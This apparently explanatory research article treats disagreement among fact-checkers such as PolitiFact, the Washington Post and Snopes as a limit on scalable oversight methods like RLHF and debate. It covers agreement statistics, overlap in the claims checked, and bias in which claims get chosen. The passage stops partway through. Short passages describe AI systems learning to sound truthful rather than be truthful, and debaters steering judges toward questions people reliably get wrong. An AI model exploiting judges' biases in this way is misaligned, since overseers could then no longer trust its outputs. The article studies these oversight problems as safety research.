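# Expert disagreement on contested factual claims as a limit on scalable oversight

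## Why does overseeing AI call for a judge who knows the truth?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. In most of these methods, a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides which answer is better, and training pushes the AI towards answers like the one chosen. On factual questions, this works well only if the judge's verdicts usually match the truth. Professional fact-checkers offer a way to examine that assumption, because several organisations sometimes judge the same claim independently and publish their verdicts.

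One such claim came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who said in July 2018 that a study from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, showed that his Medicare for All plan for public health insurance would save Americans $2 trillion over ten years. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact traced the figure to one of two scenarios in the study. In the other, the plan controls costs less well and national health spending rises by almost $3.3 trillion, which independent experts considered at least as plausible. PolitiFact decided that Sanders's word "would" was too strong and rated the claim Half True. Glenn Kessler, then the Washington Post's fact-checker, gave Sanders three "Pinocchios" out of four, according to The Week's *Fact checkers have a Medicare-for-all problem*, an opinion column that sided with Sanders. The Post complained that Democrats had seized on "one cherry-picked fact"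 and ignored the rest of the study, as quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *WaPo Fact Check*. Kessler said in a Finger Lakes Public Radio interview, *Glenn Kessler reflects on 14 years as the Washington Post's Fact Checker* (2025), that three Pinocchios mean mostly false and two mean half true.

Both fact-checkers had the same study and faulted Sanders for much the same omission, but they gave it different weight. A developer training an AI system to rate claims like this one would have to decide whether the system should answer Half True, answer mostly false, or set out the two scenarios and decline to rate. Training it towards either rating would penalise an answer that a competent fact-checker has defended in print. The Sanders statement is a contested claim, meaning a factual claim on which competent evaluators with access to the same evidence give different verdicts.

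### Where the judge enters

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fine-tuning language models, people score a model's outputs or pick the better of two. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The first model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the human raters act as its judge through the reward model. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this process trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

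Debate helps the judge by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning side. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win will learn to avoid claims that its opponent could refute. Typically the debaters narrow the dispute step by step, and the judge decides only the last sub-question. For example, a debate on whether Medicare for All would lower national spending might narrow to whether strong cost control is plausible, and the judge's verdict on that point would decide the original question.

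Researchers compare debate with consultancy to test whether having an opponent makes a difference. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, and the judge can question it but hears no opposing argument. Michael and colleagues assigned the wrong answer half the time and intended this as a worst-case version of human feedback.

Debate changes the information available to the judge, but it still needs verdicts that favour the correct answer often enough. Buhl and colleagues call this "good human input" and list it among the key assumptions of their safety argument. In the theory of debate, this assumption is part of a formal model of the judge.

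### Truth, label and verdict

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, whatever any judge says about it. A reference label is the recorded answer used as ground truth in a dataset or training process, and it may be wrong. A verdict is what one judge decides on one occasion.

The scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used shows how the verdict, the reference label and the ground truth fit together. Their judges had to choose between two answers about a short story they had not read, and they gave a probability for each. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the recorded answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of argument. Before that deduction, a judge who put 80% on the recorded answer scored about −0.32, and one who put 20% on it scored about −2.32. The probabilities are the verdict, and the recorded answer is the reference label. The ground truth is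 whatever the story supports, and it affects the score only through the label. If someone had recorded the wrong answer to a question, judges who favored the right answer would have scored lower than those who favored the wrong one.

Fact-checkers' verdicts can go wrong in this way too. In October 2011 PolitiFact rated a claim by Vice President Joe Biden Mostly True, although it had doubts about the figures he gave for rapes. *When fact-checkers disagree* (Holan, 2011) explains why other fact-checkers had reached different conclusions. PolitiFact then found stronger evidence that the figures were wrong and changed the rating to Half True. A dataset compiled between the two ratings would have stored "Mostly True" as the reference label, and a system that answered "Half True" would have lost marks.

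### What fact-checkers do

A fact-checker is an organisation that publishes verdicts on whether public claims are true, and it must first choose which claims to check. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) puts the number of false claims at hundreds of thousands a day, so nearly all of them go unchecked. Adair (2013), a co-founder of PolitiFact, described staff searching speeches, advertisements and social media for statements that were verifiable and important, and that would make a typical person wonder whether they were true.

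The writer next asks the speaker for a source, looks for original data and, at PolitiFact, interviews experts on the record. The writer then recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The researcher Lucas Graves sat in on 25 of these meetings. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, he found that two of three editors had to agree, that they were usually unanimous, and that meetings often took 10 to 15 minutes but occasionally took hours. PolitiFact's editor told the American Press Institute that panels sometimes split over whether a claim is, for example, half true or mostly true.

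PolitiFact, the Post and Snopes, a website that began by investigating internet rumours, all use graded ratings. Their scales line up roughly as follows.

| PolitiFact | Washington Post Fact Checker | Snopes |
|---|---|---|
| True: accurate, nothing significant missing | Geppetto Checkmark: true | True |
| Mostly True: accurate but needs clarification | One Pinocchio: some omission or exaggeration, no outright falsehood | Mostly True |
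| Half True: partly accurate, leaves out important details or context | Two Pinocchios: significant omission or exaggeration, perhaps some factual error | Mixture |
| Mostly False: an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | Three Pinocchios: significant factual error or obvious contradiction | Mostly False |
| False: not accurate | Four Pinocchios: "whoppers" | False |
| Pants on Fire: not accurate, and ridiculous | Four Pinocchios | False |

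Ratings in the same row may not be equivalent. Holan, by then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute that now owns PolitiFact, that one Pinocchio could correspond to Mostly True or Half True, and two Pinocchios to Half True or Mostly False. Kessler gave the Geppetto Checkmark only to claims that were unexpectedly true, and he might add Pinocchios when a politician repeated an already debunked claim, so the number of Pinocchios partly reflects the speaker's conduct.

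Fact-checkers can define the same label differently. PolitiFact rates a statement Mostly False when it leaves out facts that would change the impression it gives. LaCapria (2018) gave a story the same rating for Snopes in *Was a Russian Woman 'Embalmed Alive' with a 'Formalin Drip'?*. Snopes's published definition at the time was that a claim's primary elements are demonstrably false, though some side details may be accurate. Snopes also has labels that don't measure how true a claim is, such as Satire, Miscaptioned and Unproven.

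FactCheck.org, another large American fact-checker, gives no ratings. Its former director Brooks Jackson argued that the difference between one Pinocchio and two is a matter of personal judgment. His example, which Ballotpedia reproduces, was a senator's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative. The poll behind it put conservatives at 40%, more than moderates or liberals but well short of a majority. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later Half True. Jackson would have called it false and explained what the senator could have said correctly.

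Researchers often simplify ratings to true or false, and the result depends on where they divide the scale. If Half True and two Pinocchios count as true and anything worse counts as false, the Sanders claim becomes true according to PolitiFact and false according to the Post, though the two ratings were one step apart.

### How good a test case they are

Fact-checkers are good stand-ins for the judge in an oversight method. They judge claims for a living, have time to look things up, and publish their reasons, so an outsider can often see why two of them differed. They mostly work independently, though they do read each other. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which PolitiFact cited a Snopes check from three days earlier before reaching its own verdict. Fact-checkers also acknowledge that their verdicts can be disputed. Adair wrote that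 "reasonable people can reach different conclusions about a claim". If judges working under these conditions still disagree, a developer has little reason to expect unanimity from raters with less time and training.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. A rater in a training process judges whatever outputs the developer supplies, while fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and they choose suspicious ones. Lee and colleagues found that only about 11% of PolitiFact's articles ended in True or Mostly True, compared with about 29% at Snopes. PolitiFact also says in *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* that it more often checks the party in power.

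Fact-checkers also write to attract readers. Holan compared ratings to the stars that critics give films or restaurants, which draw people into the longer article. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker, which is sensible for holding politicians to account but means that a claim can get a poor rating for lack of support before anyone has shown it to be false. Fact-checkers also deal mostly with politics and viral rumour, which leave more room for dispute than much of what people want AI to do, such as writing a program that passes its tests. How often fact-checkers disagree is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI raters would, though it is better evidence about what happens when the question itself is hard to define precisely.

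### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of claims on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that judges can match by luck, especially when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two fact-checkers, A and B, each give a bottom-line verdict on the same 100 claims. The numbers are invented.

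| | B: true | B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: false | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 claims, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 30% of claims true. If they gave verdicts at those rates without looking at the claims, both would say "true" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both would say "false" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

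Kappa falls if the two fact-checkers still agree on 80% of claims but their verdicts are more lopsided. If both say "false" on 80 claims and each says "true" on a different 10 that the other calls "false", chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. This matters in practice because fact-checkers mostly check dubious claims.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, applied this kind of measure to PolitiFact and the Post. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a kappa of 0.52, the same as in the first invented table, and called it much too low for social-science coding. Editors at both organisations objected to how the draft had matched their scales. Basic kappa also ignores how far apart two ratings are, so Half True against Mostly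 False counts as much as True against Pants on Fire.

### Agreement, accuracy and two kinds of error

Neither measure shows who is right. In the first table, A and B differ on 20 claims, and if every claim is either true or false, one of them is wrong each time. That makes at least 20 errors in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. They could both be right about all 80 claims on which they agree, or both be wrong about all of them, in which case their average accuracy would be 10%. Nobody expects professionals to do that badly, but shared mistakes have obvious sources. For instance, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org both rely on government statistics, and an error in the statistics would mislead both.

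Training depends on whether judges' mistakes cancel out. Averaging many judgments removes random error, which varies from one judgment to the next, but not systematic error, which goes in the same direction each time or is shared by many judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they are all wrong about the same claims, the majority is right 80% of the time, and adding more judges like them does not change that.

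The two ratings of the Sanders claim could reflect either kind, and one pair of verdicts isn't enough to tell which. Kessler told Poynter that the line between two and three Pinocchios is "fuzzy", so the claim might have earned two on another day. Or the Post might have been consistently harder than PolitiFact on politicians who quote one number from a study, and then a hundred more ratings would show the same gap.

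Systematic bias is the greater worry for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a government research agenda, describes human judges' biases as "highly correlated across time and across different judges". Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their safety argument to research questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias. A debater can also learn where judges are consistently biased. One open problem the institute lists is how to design a debate that stops a system from steering the judge towards the questions that people reliably get wrong.

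## How often do fact-checkers choose the same claims?

In the largest studies, roughly 6% to 10% of published fact-checks cover a claim that another check also covers. The share depends on which fact-checkers the researchers compare, which total they divide by and what they count as the same claim. This small overlap makes it hard to tell random error from systematic error, because researchers need many claims that two fact-checkers have both judged.

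Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election, and Lee and colleagues compared Snopes with PolitiFact on all topics. Two other studies were much broader. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) covers English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations that have signed an international or European code of standards for fact-checkers. *Lost in translation* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) covers fact-checks in 95 languages, and its journal version uses a larger collection.

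| Study | Checks compared | How the researchers matched claims | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | 1,178 by PolitiFact and 325 by the Post | By hand | 77 claims, or about one statement in ten |
| Lee and colleagues | 11,639 by Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact | Software, by shared words | 749 of the Snopes claims (6.4%) |
| Altuncu and colleagues | 118,112 by 39 fact-checkers | Software, by similar meaning | 7,327 checks (6.2%), covering 2,977 distinct claims |
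| Quelle and colleagues, journal version | 264,487 in 95 languages | Software, by similar meaning | 10.26% of claims checked more than once |

The same matches can produce quite different percentages. Lim's 77 matching claims are 6.5% of PolitiFact's checks but 24% of the Post's, because the Post published far fewer. Counting both organisations' checks of each claim gives 154 of 1,503 checks, or about one in ten. In the *FACTors* data, 6.2% of the checks overlap, but only 2.6% of the distinct claims do (2,977 of 113,762), since a claim checked by three organisations counts as three checks but one claim. Quelle and colleagues removed near-identical entries by the same publisher, but a publisher's new check of an old rumour could still count as a repeat if it was worded differently.

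Overlap rises when fact-checkers cover the same events. Altuncu and colleagues cite a study of five Brazilian fact-checkers during the 2022 presidential election, in which 142 of 600 checks (24%) overlapped. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that the Australian Associated Press's fact-checking unit shared fewer than 1% of its claims with Snopes or PolitiFact.

### Deciding that two claims are the same

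Lim's two raters read the titles of the checks and sorted them into those about the same statement, those about a similar one (which they called "murky") and the rest. Sorting 100,000 checks by hand is impractical, so the larger studies use software. It turns each claim into a list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of every pair, a score that is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers then pick a threshold and count every pair that scores above it as a match.

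Lee and colleagues' method represents each claim numerically by the words it contains, with more weight on rare words. They tested it on Lim's hand-sorted data. At a threshold of 0.5, 75% of the matches it reported were real, and it found 69% of the real matches. If those rates carried over to Snopes and PolitiFact, about 562 of the 749 reported matches would be real and the true total would be about 814, or 7.0% of Snopes's claims. False matches and missed matches nearly cancel out in the overlap figure, but false matches can still distort comparisons of verdicts because they can look like disagreements. For example, the software paired a Snopes check of the claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, with a PolitiFact check of the claim that only one person died that day.

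The other two teams used language models that give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, even when the words differ. Altuncu and colleagues labelled 1,000 pairs by hand and set the threshold at 0.88, where 95% of the accepted pairs were real matches. A threshold that strict also rejects some real matches, so 6.2% is probably too low. Their collection also lacks the Washington Post, Reuters and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, whose websites they could not scrape.

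Small changes in the threshold greatly affect how many matches are found. In the first version of their study, which covered 251,590 checks, Quelle and colleagues found that 32.4% had a match at a threshold of 0.8, 11.7% at 0.875 and 7.1% at 0.9. They chose 0.875, partly because it kept groups of matching claims furthest apart. Coders then examined the least similar pair in each of 100 groups and found that 7 of the pairs were about different claims. This is reasonable evidence that the groups are sound, but it doesn't show how many matches the software missed. We can therefore learn little about fact-checkers from the difference between 6% in one study and 10% in another.

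### The study that found 77%

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports a far higher overlap. Of 513 statements by Donald Trump as president that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, it found 397 (77.4%) in a Washington Post database.

The Post's database explains most of the gap. The Post's Fact Checker usually picks a few claims to write about, but it tried to evaluate everything Trump said in public and had listed 30,573 false or misleading statements by the end of his term. Almost anything PolitiFact chose was likely to be in a list that long, so the 77% is best read as a measure of how complete the list was. In the reverse comparison, 397 is only about 1.3% of 30,573.

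The matching rules were also fairly generous. Two coders looked for a shared phrase of about two to five words, the same topic, and dates no more than three days apart. When the wording made a phrase match impossible, topic and date were enough. The coders agreed on 92.8% of the statements before discussing the rest.

Although 116 statements had no match, the Post may have checked some of them. The database included only statements that earned at least two Pinocchios, so it would leave out any that the Post rated more leniently. This may be why 65% of PolitiFact's Half True statements appeared in it, compared with about 80% of those with worse ratings.

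Markowitz and colleagues also drew 100 of PolitiFact's Trump checks at random and looked for the same claims at Snopes and FactCheck.org, which had not tried to cover everything. Snopes had checked 8 of them, and FactCheck.org had checked 21, including all 8 that Snopes had checked. Neither had checked the other 79, even though Trump was the most closely watched politician in the country.

### Nine newsrooms and four debates

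*A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues, 2019) records which sentences nine news and fact-checking organisations chose to check from the transcripts of the four televised debates of the 2016 presidential campaign, three presidential and one vice-presidential. All nine worked from the same 5,415 sentences, so differences between their choices cannot be due to different source material, as low overlap between archives could be.

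Of the sentences, 880 were marked by at least one of the nine organisations. Of those, 492 were marked by only one, 197 by three or more, and one by all nine. Gencheva and colleagues attribute the differences to editorial line, since none of the organisations was trying to be exhaustive.

The figure of one in 880 overstates the disagreement. The Post marked only 95 sentences, so at most 95 could have been marked by all nine organisations, and unanimity among nine is a strict standard. Agreement between pairs is a fairer measure. When one organisation marked a sentence, any other given organisation had also marked it about 24% of the time on average. If each had chosen its actual number of sentences at random, the rate would have been about 3%. The nine clearly shared some sense of what deserved a check, but it was far too weak for one organisation's choices to stand in for another's.

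Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how the researchers counted. When an organisation commented on a passage several sentences long, they marked every sentence in it. Two organisations could therefore have checked the same claim but had different surrounding sentences marked. The researchers marked 371 sentences for National Public Radio, about four times as many as for the Post, so many sentences were bound to have only one mark.

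### What fact-checkers look for

Fact-checkers do agree on some basic requirements for choosing a claim. For *The truth game*, Cazzamatta (2025) interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 articles that more than 20 organisations in eight countries published in 2022. Three conditions came first: the claim has to be a matter of fact, there has to be enough data to check it, and it has to have spread widely enough that a check won't give it publicity it would otherwise lack.

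Far more claims pass those tests than fact-checkers can check, and organisations prioritise them differently. Cazzamatta found that independent organisations gave particular weight to requests from users, while newspapers, broadcasters and global news agencies gave more weight to timeliness. Independent organisations, newspapers and broadcasters also cared more than the agencies about the prominence of a claim's source, and checked public figures slightly more often. These associations were moderate, so an organisation's type would not predict its choices very well.

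Fact-checkers' published policies for choosing claims also differ. Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, compared several and found no shared definition of a claim worth checking. Snopes chooses claims based on readers' searches, reader submissions and trending topics, and says it avoids judging for itself whether a claim is important. Full Fact, a British fact-checker, picks topics of national interest on which it has expertise and can find reference sources. FactCheck.org changes its focus with the electoral calendar, from presidential candidates to Senate candidates to sitting members of Congress. It also asks the speaker for evidence before it starts checking a claim, and publishes nothing if the evidence is good enough.

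That last habit is one reason archives of fact-checks contain so few true claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sorts 214,646 checks from around the world into three groups: 76.3% false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. This large imbalance also makes two fact-checkers' verdicts more likely to match.

Money and staff also shape the choice. By 2025 Agence France-Presse had about 150 journalists in its fact-checking unit, and the Spanish agency EFE had nine. Both units, like those at Reuters and the German agency dpa, worked with Meta, which paid fact-checkers to examine posts on its platforms and gave them a pool of suspect content. *Fact‐Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* (Cazzamatta, 2025) examined 860 of the four agencies' articles and found that 90% to 100% of those from each agency except dpa dealt with online rumours. A fact-checker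 that spends its time on anonymous posts will rarely choose the same claims as one that follows speeches in parliament.

Some criteria are also hard to apply consistently. *What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) reports interviews with ten fact-checkers in Germany and Austria. They could measure a claim's reach in likes and shares, and those numbers clearly affected their decisions. They had no such measure of a claim's relevance to people's lives, and judged it in team meetings. Two teams with the same written criteria could easily choose different claims after such meetings.

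### Does party affect the choice?

Critics often suspect fact-checkers of seeking out one side's falsehoods. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 35,014 statements that Snopes and PolitiFact checked between 2008 and 2023. The false statements were 88.1% more likely than the true ones to mention a Democrat and 26.5% less likely to mention a Republican.

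This finding concerns the people a statement mentions, not the people who made it. A false rumour about Hillary Clinton counts as a mention of a Democrat, whoever started it. Chuai and colleagues also found that false statements naming politicians leaned more towards the Republican side than true ones did. This pattern could have arisen because fact-checkers looked for attacks on Democrats, or equally because more false attacks on Democrats were circulating.

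Researchers can't tell from published checks alone whether a fact-checker checked more false claims about one party because more were circulating or because it favoured one side. Suppose that 200 false claims about one party and 100 about the other are circulating, and a fact-checker picks 10% of each, publishing 20 checks about the first party and 10 about the second. Now suppose that 150 false claims are circulating about each party, but the fact-checker favours one side and again publishes 20 and 10. The published totals are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need a count of all the checkable claims, including those that nobody checked. Debate transcripts come closest, since they record every sentence, but someone would still have to decide which sentences were checkable and which were false.

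Markowitz and colleagues also repeated their comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days as president. PolitiFact had rated 11 of his statements Half True or worse, and 6 of them (54.5%) were among the 78 that the Post had checked. They took this, along with their other results, as evidence against an ideological effect, though they urged caution about the numbers. Eleven statements, matched by one coder, are too few to show much. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 79%, which just includes the 77.4% found for Trump. The Post's list was also far shorter for Biden, which would lower the overlap regardless of politics. More fundamentally, overlap is a poor test of bias, because two fact-checkers that favoured the same party in the same way would choose many of the same claims.

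Comparing how several fact-checkers in one country treat the same politician is more informative, because they all draw on the same supply of claims. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (Singh, Masud and Chakraborty, 2024) makes this comparison for three American and three Indian organisations. Within each country, the organisations covered nearly the same politicians but often different claims about them. The study also used the language model GPT-3.5 to judge whether each article helped or hurt the politicians it named, and turned the results into a score from −1 to 1. Rahul Gandhi, an Indian opposition leader, scored −0.07 at Boom, −0.28 at Alt News and −0.66 at OpIndia.

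Singh and colleagues treat a score of zero as neutral. This is doubtful, because a politician who says more false things should attract more damaging checks. But the differences between the organisations' scores don't depend on that assumption, so at least one of the three must have selected or presented claims about Gandhi differently from the others. We can't tell from the scores which of them, if any, was fair.

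### Choosing which AI outputs to examine

Developers face a similar problem because a widely used AI system produces far more text than people can read, so a person or a program must choose which outputs a judge sees. Even a very good judge can't correct a false answer that nobody selects.

If reviewers of AI outputs agreed only as well as the nine newsrooms did, each would skip most of what an equally qualified colleague would have examined. Adding reviewers improves coverage. Together the nine organisations marked 880 sentences, more than twice as many as National Public Radio alone. But 492 of those were each marked by only one organisation, so a developer would have just one verdict on more than half of them. Getting second opinions means assigning the same outputs to several reviewers, which leaves less time for finding new ones.

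Written guidelines may not make fact-checkers' choices much more similar. The team behind ClaimBuster, a program that scores sentences by how much they deserve checking, gave students, professors and journalists the same instructions for labelling sentences from presidential debates. According to Gencheva and colleagues, the team had to discard about 60% of the sentences because the labellers disagreed.

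When software chooses which claims to check, its training data can reflect the disagreement among fact-checkers. Allein and Moens describe a widely used dataset of 8,946 sentences from debates and speeches, 282 of them labelled "checkworthy" because FactCheck.org had checked them. The rest are labelled not worth checking, including any that FactCheck.org looked into and dropped once the speaker had produced good evidence. A program that learns from these labels is trained to reproduce one organisation's choices. Gencheva and colleagues instead trained theirs on the choices of all nine newsrooms. Of the 50 sentences it ranked highest in each debate, 60% had been chosen by at least one newsroom, against 16% for a random ranking. Such a program can help draw up a list of candidates, but if the list is too long, someone still has to decide whose priorities should count.

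A developer could avoid this issue by examining outputs at random. With reliable judges, a random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no dangerous outputs about 90% of the time. To find such outputs, reviewers have to look where they expect problems, and they will not all expect them in the same places.

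## When two fact-checkers judge the same claim, how often do they agree?

Two fact-checkers using a graded scale give the same rating to roughly two-thirds of the claims they have both checked. Altuncu and colleagues report that Lim found identical ratings for 49 of the 77 claims that both PolitiFact and the Washington Post had judged (64%). They also report that verdicts agreed in 97 of 142 overlapping checks by five Brazilian organisations (68%) in Lelo's *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* (2023). Lee and colleagues found identical ratings for 521 of 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked (70%).

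These figures are close, and Lim's sample is so small that its 95% confidence interval, about 53% to 74%, contains the other two. The conclusions differ much more. Lelo describes "a widespread lack of consistency", while Lee and colleagues report high agreement and only one real contradiction in 749 claims. In other studies, agreement ranges from just under half to nearly 100%. Most of this spread comes from how researchers count disagreements and which claims they include.

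### Ratings one step apart

Lim put both organisations' ratings on a five-point scale. They rated 28 claims differently, but 22 of those ratings were close, according to the Wikipedia article *Fact checking*. Agreement is therefore 64% if only identical ratings count, and 92% if close ratings count too.

Cohen's kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, cite Lim's published figure as 0.47, and The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, identifies it as Cohen's kappa on the five-point scale. With observed agreement of 0.64, a kappa of 0.47 implies chance agreement of about 0.31, meaning the two organisations would have matched on nearly a third of the claims if they had assigned ratings at random in their usual proportions.

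Lim described "little agreement" in the abstract of the 2017 draft, which Marginal Revolution posted, even though the draft's kappa was higher, at 0.52. In the milder published abstract, Lim writes that the organisations did "fairly well on outright falsehoods or obvious truths" but agreed much less often on claims in the Half True or Mostly False range.

The draft caused a stir because Lim had also reduced the ratings to true or false, counting Half True and two Pinocchios as true. By that count, 14 claims had "completely opposite" ratings, which led to headlines such as "Great, Even Fact-Checkers Can't Agree On What Is True". Poynter counted 15 in the draft's data, which covered 71 matching claims. None of the 15 had been called fully true by one organisation and false or mostly false by the other. Seven had neighbouring ratings that fell on opposite sides of the dividing line. PolitiFact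 rated four of these Mostly False and the Post gave them two Pinocchios. The other three got Half True and three Pinocchios, like the Sanders claim about Medicare for All.

That defence covers only about half the cases. No other pair of neighbouring ratings falls on opposite sides of the line, so the remaining eight claims must have had ratings at least two steps apart. Eight in 71 is about one in nine, far from what the headlines suggest but still a substantial rate of disagreement between professionals.

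### From 228 disagreements to one

Lee and colleagues examined 228 pairs of fact-checks whose ratings differed. Merging Mostly True with True and Mostly False with False resolved only 35 of the differences, raising agreement from 69.6% to 74.2%. They then read all 228 pairs and attributed all but one of the differences to causes such as different rating systems, emphasis or timing.

In 57 of the disagreements, the software had matched two different claims, and it was fair to remove these pairs. But nobody checked the 521 agreements for the same error, and two different rumours that are both rated false would count as an agreement. If a quarter of all the software's matches were wrong, as in the test on Lim's data, there would be about 187 false matches, 57 among the disagreements and 130 among the agreements. Removing all of them leaves 391 agreements in 562 real matches, or 69.6%, the same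 rate as before any were removed.

Other adjustments removed real differences. In 72 pairs, the organisations had stressed different parts of much the same claim, or Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact later called it false. If these pairs and the one acknowledged contradiction count as disagreements, the organisations disagreed on 73 of the 692 pairs that remained after the manual check, or about 11%. Each difference may have a good explanation, but a dataset that stored both organisations' ratings would still contain two different reference labels for one claim.

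### Falsehoods compared with falsehoods

Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact's and the Post's ratings of Donald Trump's statements and found only moderate agreement on how false the statements were. For the 109 statements that both organisations rated, the correlation was 0.45, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. At 0.45, one organisation's ratings account for only about a fifth of the variation in the other's.

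Agreement was nearly perfect on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire. It fell steadily as the ratings approached Half True, where the number of Pinocchios the Post gave looked almost random. Most differences were of one category, and only six were of two. One of the larger differences concerned Trump's statement that he had won awards for environmental protection. He had once received an award in his own name, for land in New York State that he donated after his plans for a golf course failed. PolitiFact rated the statement Half True because of this award, while the Post gave it four Pinocchios.

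Markowitz and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the organisations almost always agreed on overall verdicts, with one possible conflict in 64 statements. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the Post's database and the PolitiFact statements compared with it both left out favourable ratings. Any statement in both sets had therefore been rated unfavourably by both organisations.

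To look for conflicts, the researchers searched the Post's database for the exact wording of the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True. They found one match. The Post didn't necessarily consider the other 63 true, since it may never have judged some of them and may have recorded others in slightly different words.

The same study has better evidence from FactCheck.org and Snopes. Neither disagreed with PolitiFact about the truth of any of the 21 randomly drawn statements that one or both of them had also checked. But the sample is small enough that this result is compatible with an underlying conflict rate as high as about 13%. It was also an easy sample, since PolitiFact had rated 17 of the 21 statements Mostly False or worse.

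The four researchers also checked ten statements that PolitiFact and the Post had both already checked. They did this without looking at any published fact-checks. They were unanimous on eight. On each of the other two, three said "false" and the fourth leaned the same way but thought the evidence too ambiguous for a verdict.

Leaving out true statements makes bottom-line agreement look higher, because the sample can't include a statement that only one organisation considers true. It probably also makes the correlation look lower, because a correlation tends to shrink when the ratings cover only part of the scale.

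The Post abandoned its Fact Checker column after Glenn Kessler left in July 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab (2026), so researchers can no longer extend this series with new ratings from both organisations.

### Campaign advertisements and disputed topics

The highest agreement figures come from political advertisements. In papers from 2015 and 2016, the communication researcher Michelle Amazeen compared fact-checks of advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns and found the verdicts consistent. A table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from advertisements in the same two campaigns. Agreement between FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on the year and on which of them had checked the claim, and averaged about 98%.

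Poynter points out that Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. By that rule, two fact-checkers agree even if one finds a small exaggeration and the other finds a complete fabrication. Amazeen explained that earlier work had shown little correspondence between PolitiFact's scale and the Post's. One Pinocchio, for example, did not consistently mean Mostly True. This is a sensible reason to merge the categories, but it is also evidence that the organisations grade differently. According to Allen and colleagues, the 2016 paper found a correlation of 0.66 between FactCheck.org and PolitiFact on graded scales. Since FactCheck.org publishes no ratings, someone had to assign scores to its articles, which adds another source of error.

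Morgan Marietta, David Barker and Todd Bowser reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2015. They looked at how PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org had handled three disputed topics: whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has, and what effects the national debt will have. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the fact-checkers agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined racism. Marietta and colleagues found "substantial differences in the questions asked and the answers offered", as quoted in *Fact checking*.

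Their study compares topics, so it can't give a rate of agreement on individual claims. Two fact-checkers can reach different conclusions about the national debt because they examined different statements about it. But a reader who wants to know whether the debt is dangerous would still get a different impression from each, and fact-checkers may differ most on the topics where people most want someone to settle the dispute.

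### Three individual fact-checkers and 207 articles

Allen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having everyone judge the same articles using the same labels. Facebook supplied 796 links, mostly to articles its software had selected because they concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be misleading, or had spread widely. The researchers removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then drew 207 of the remaining 463 at random.

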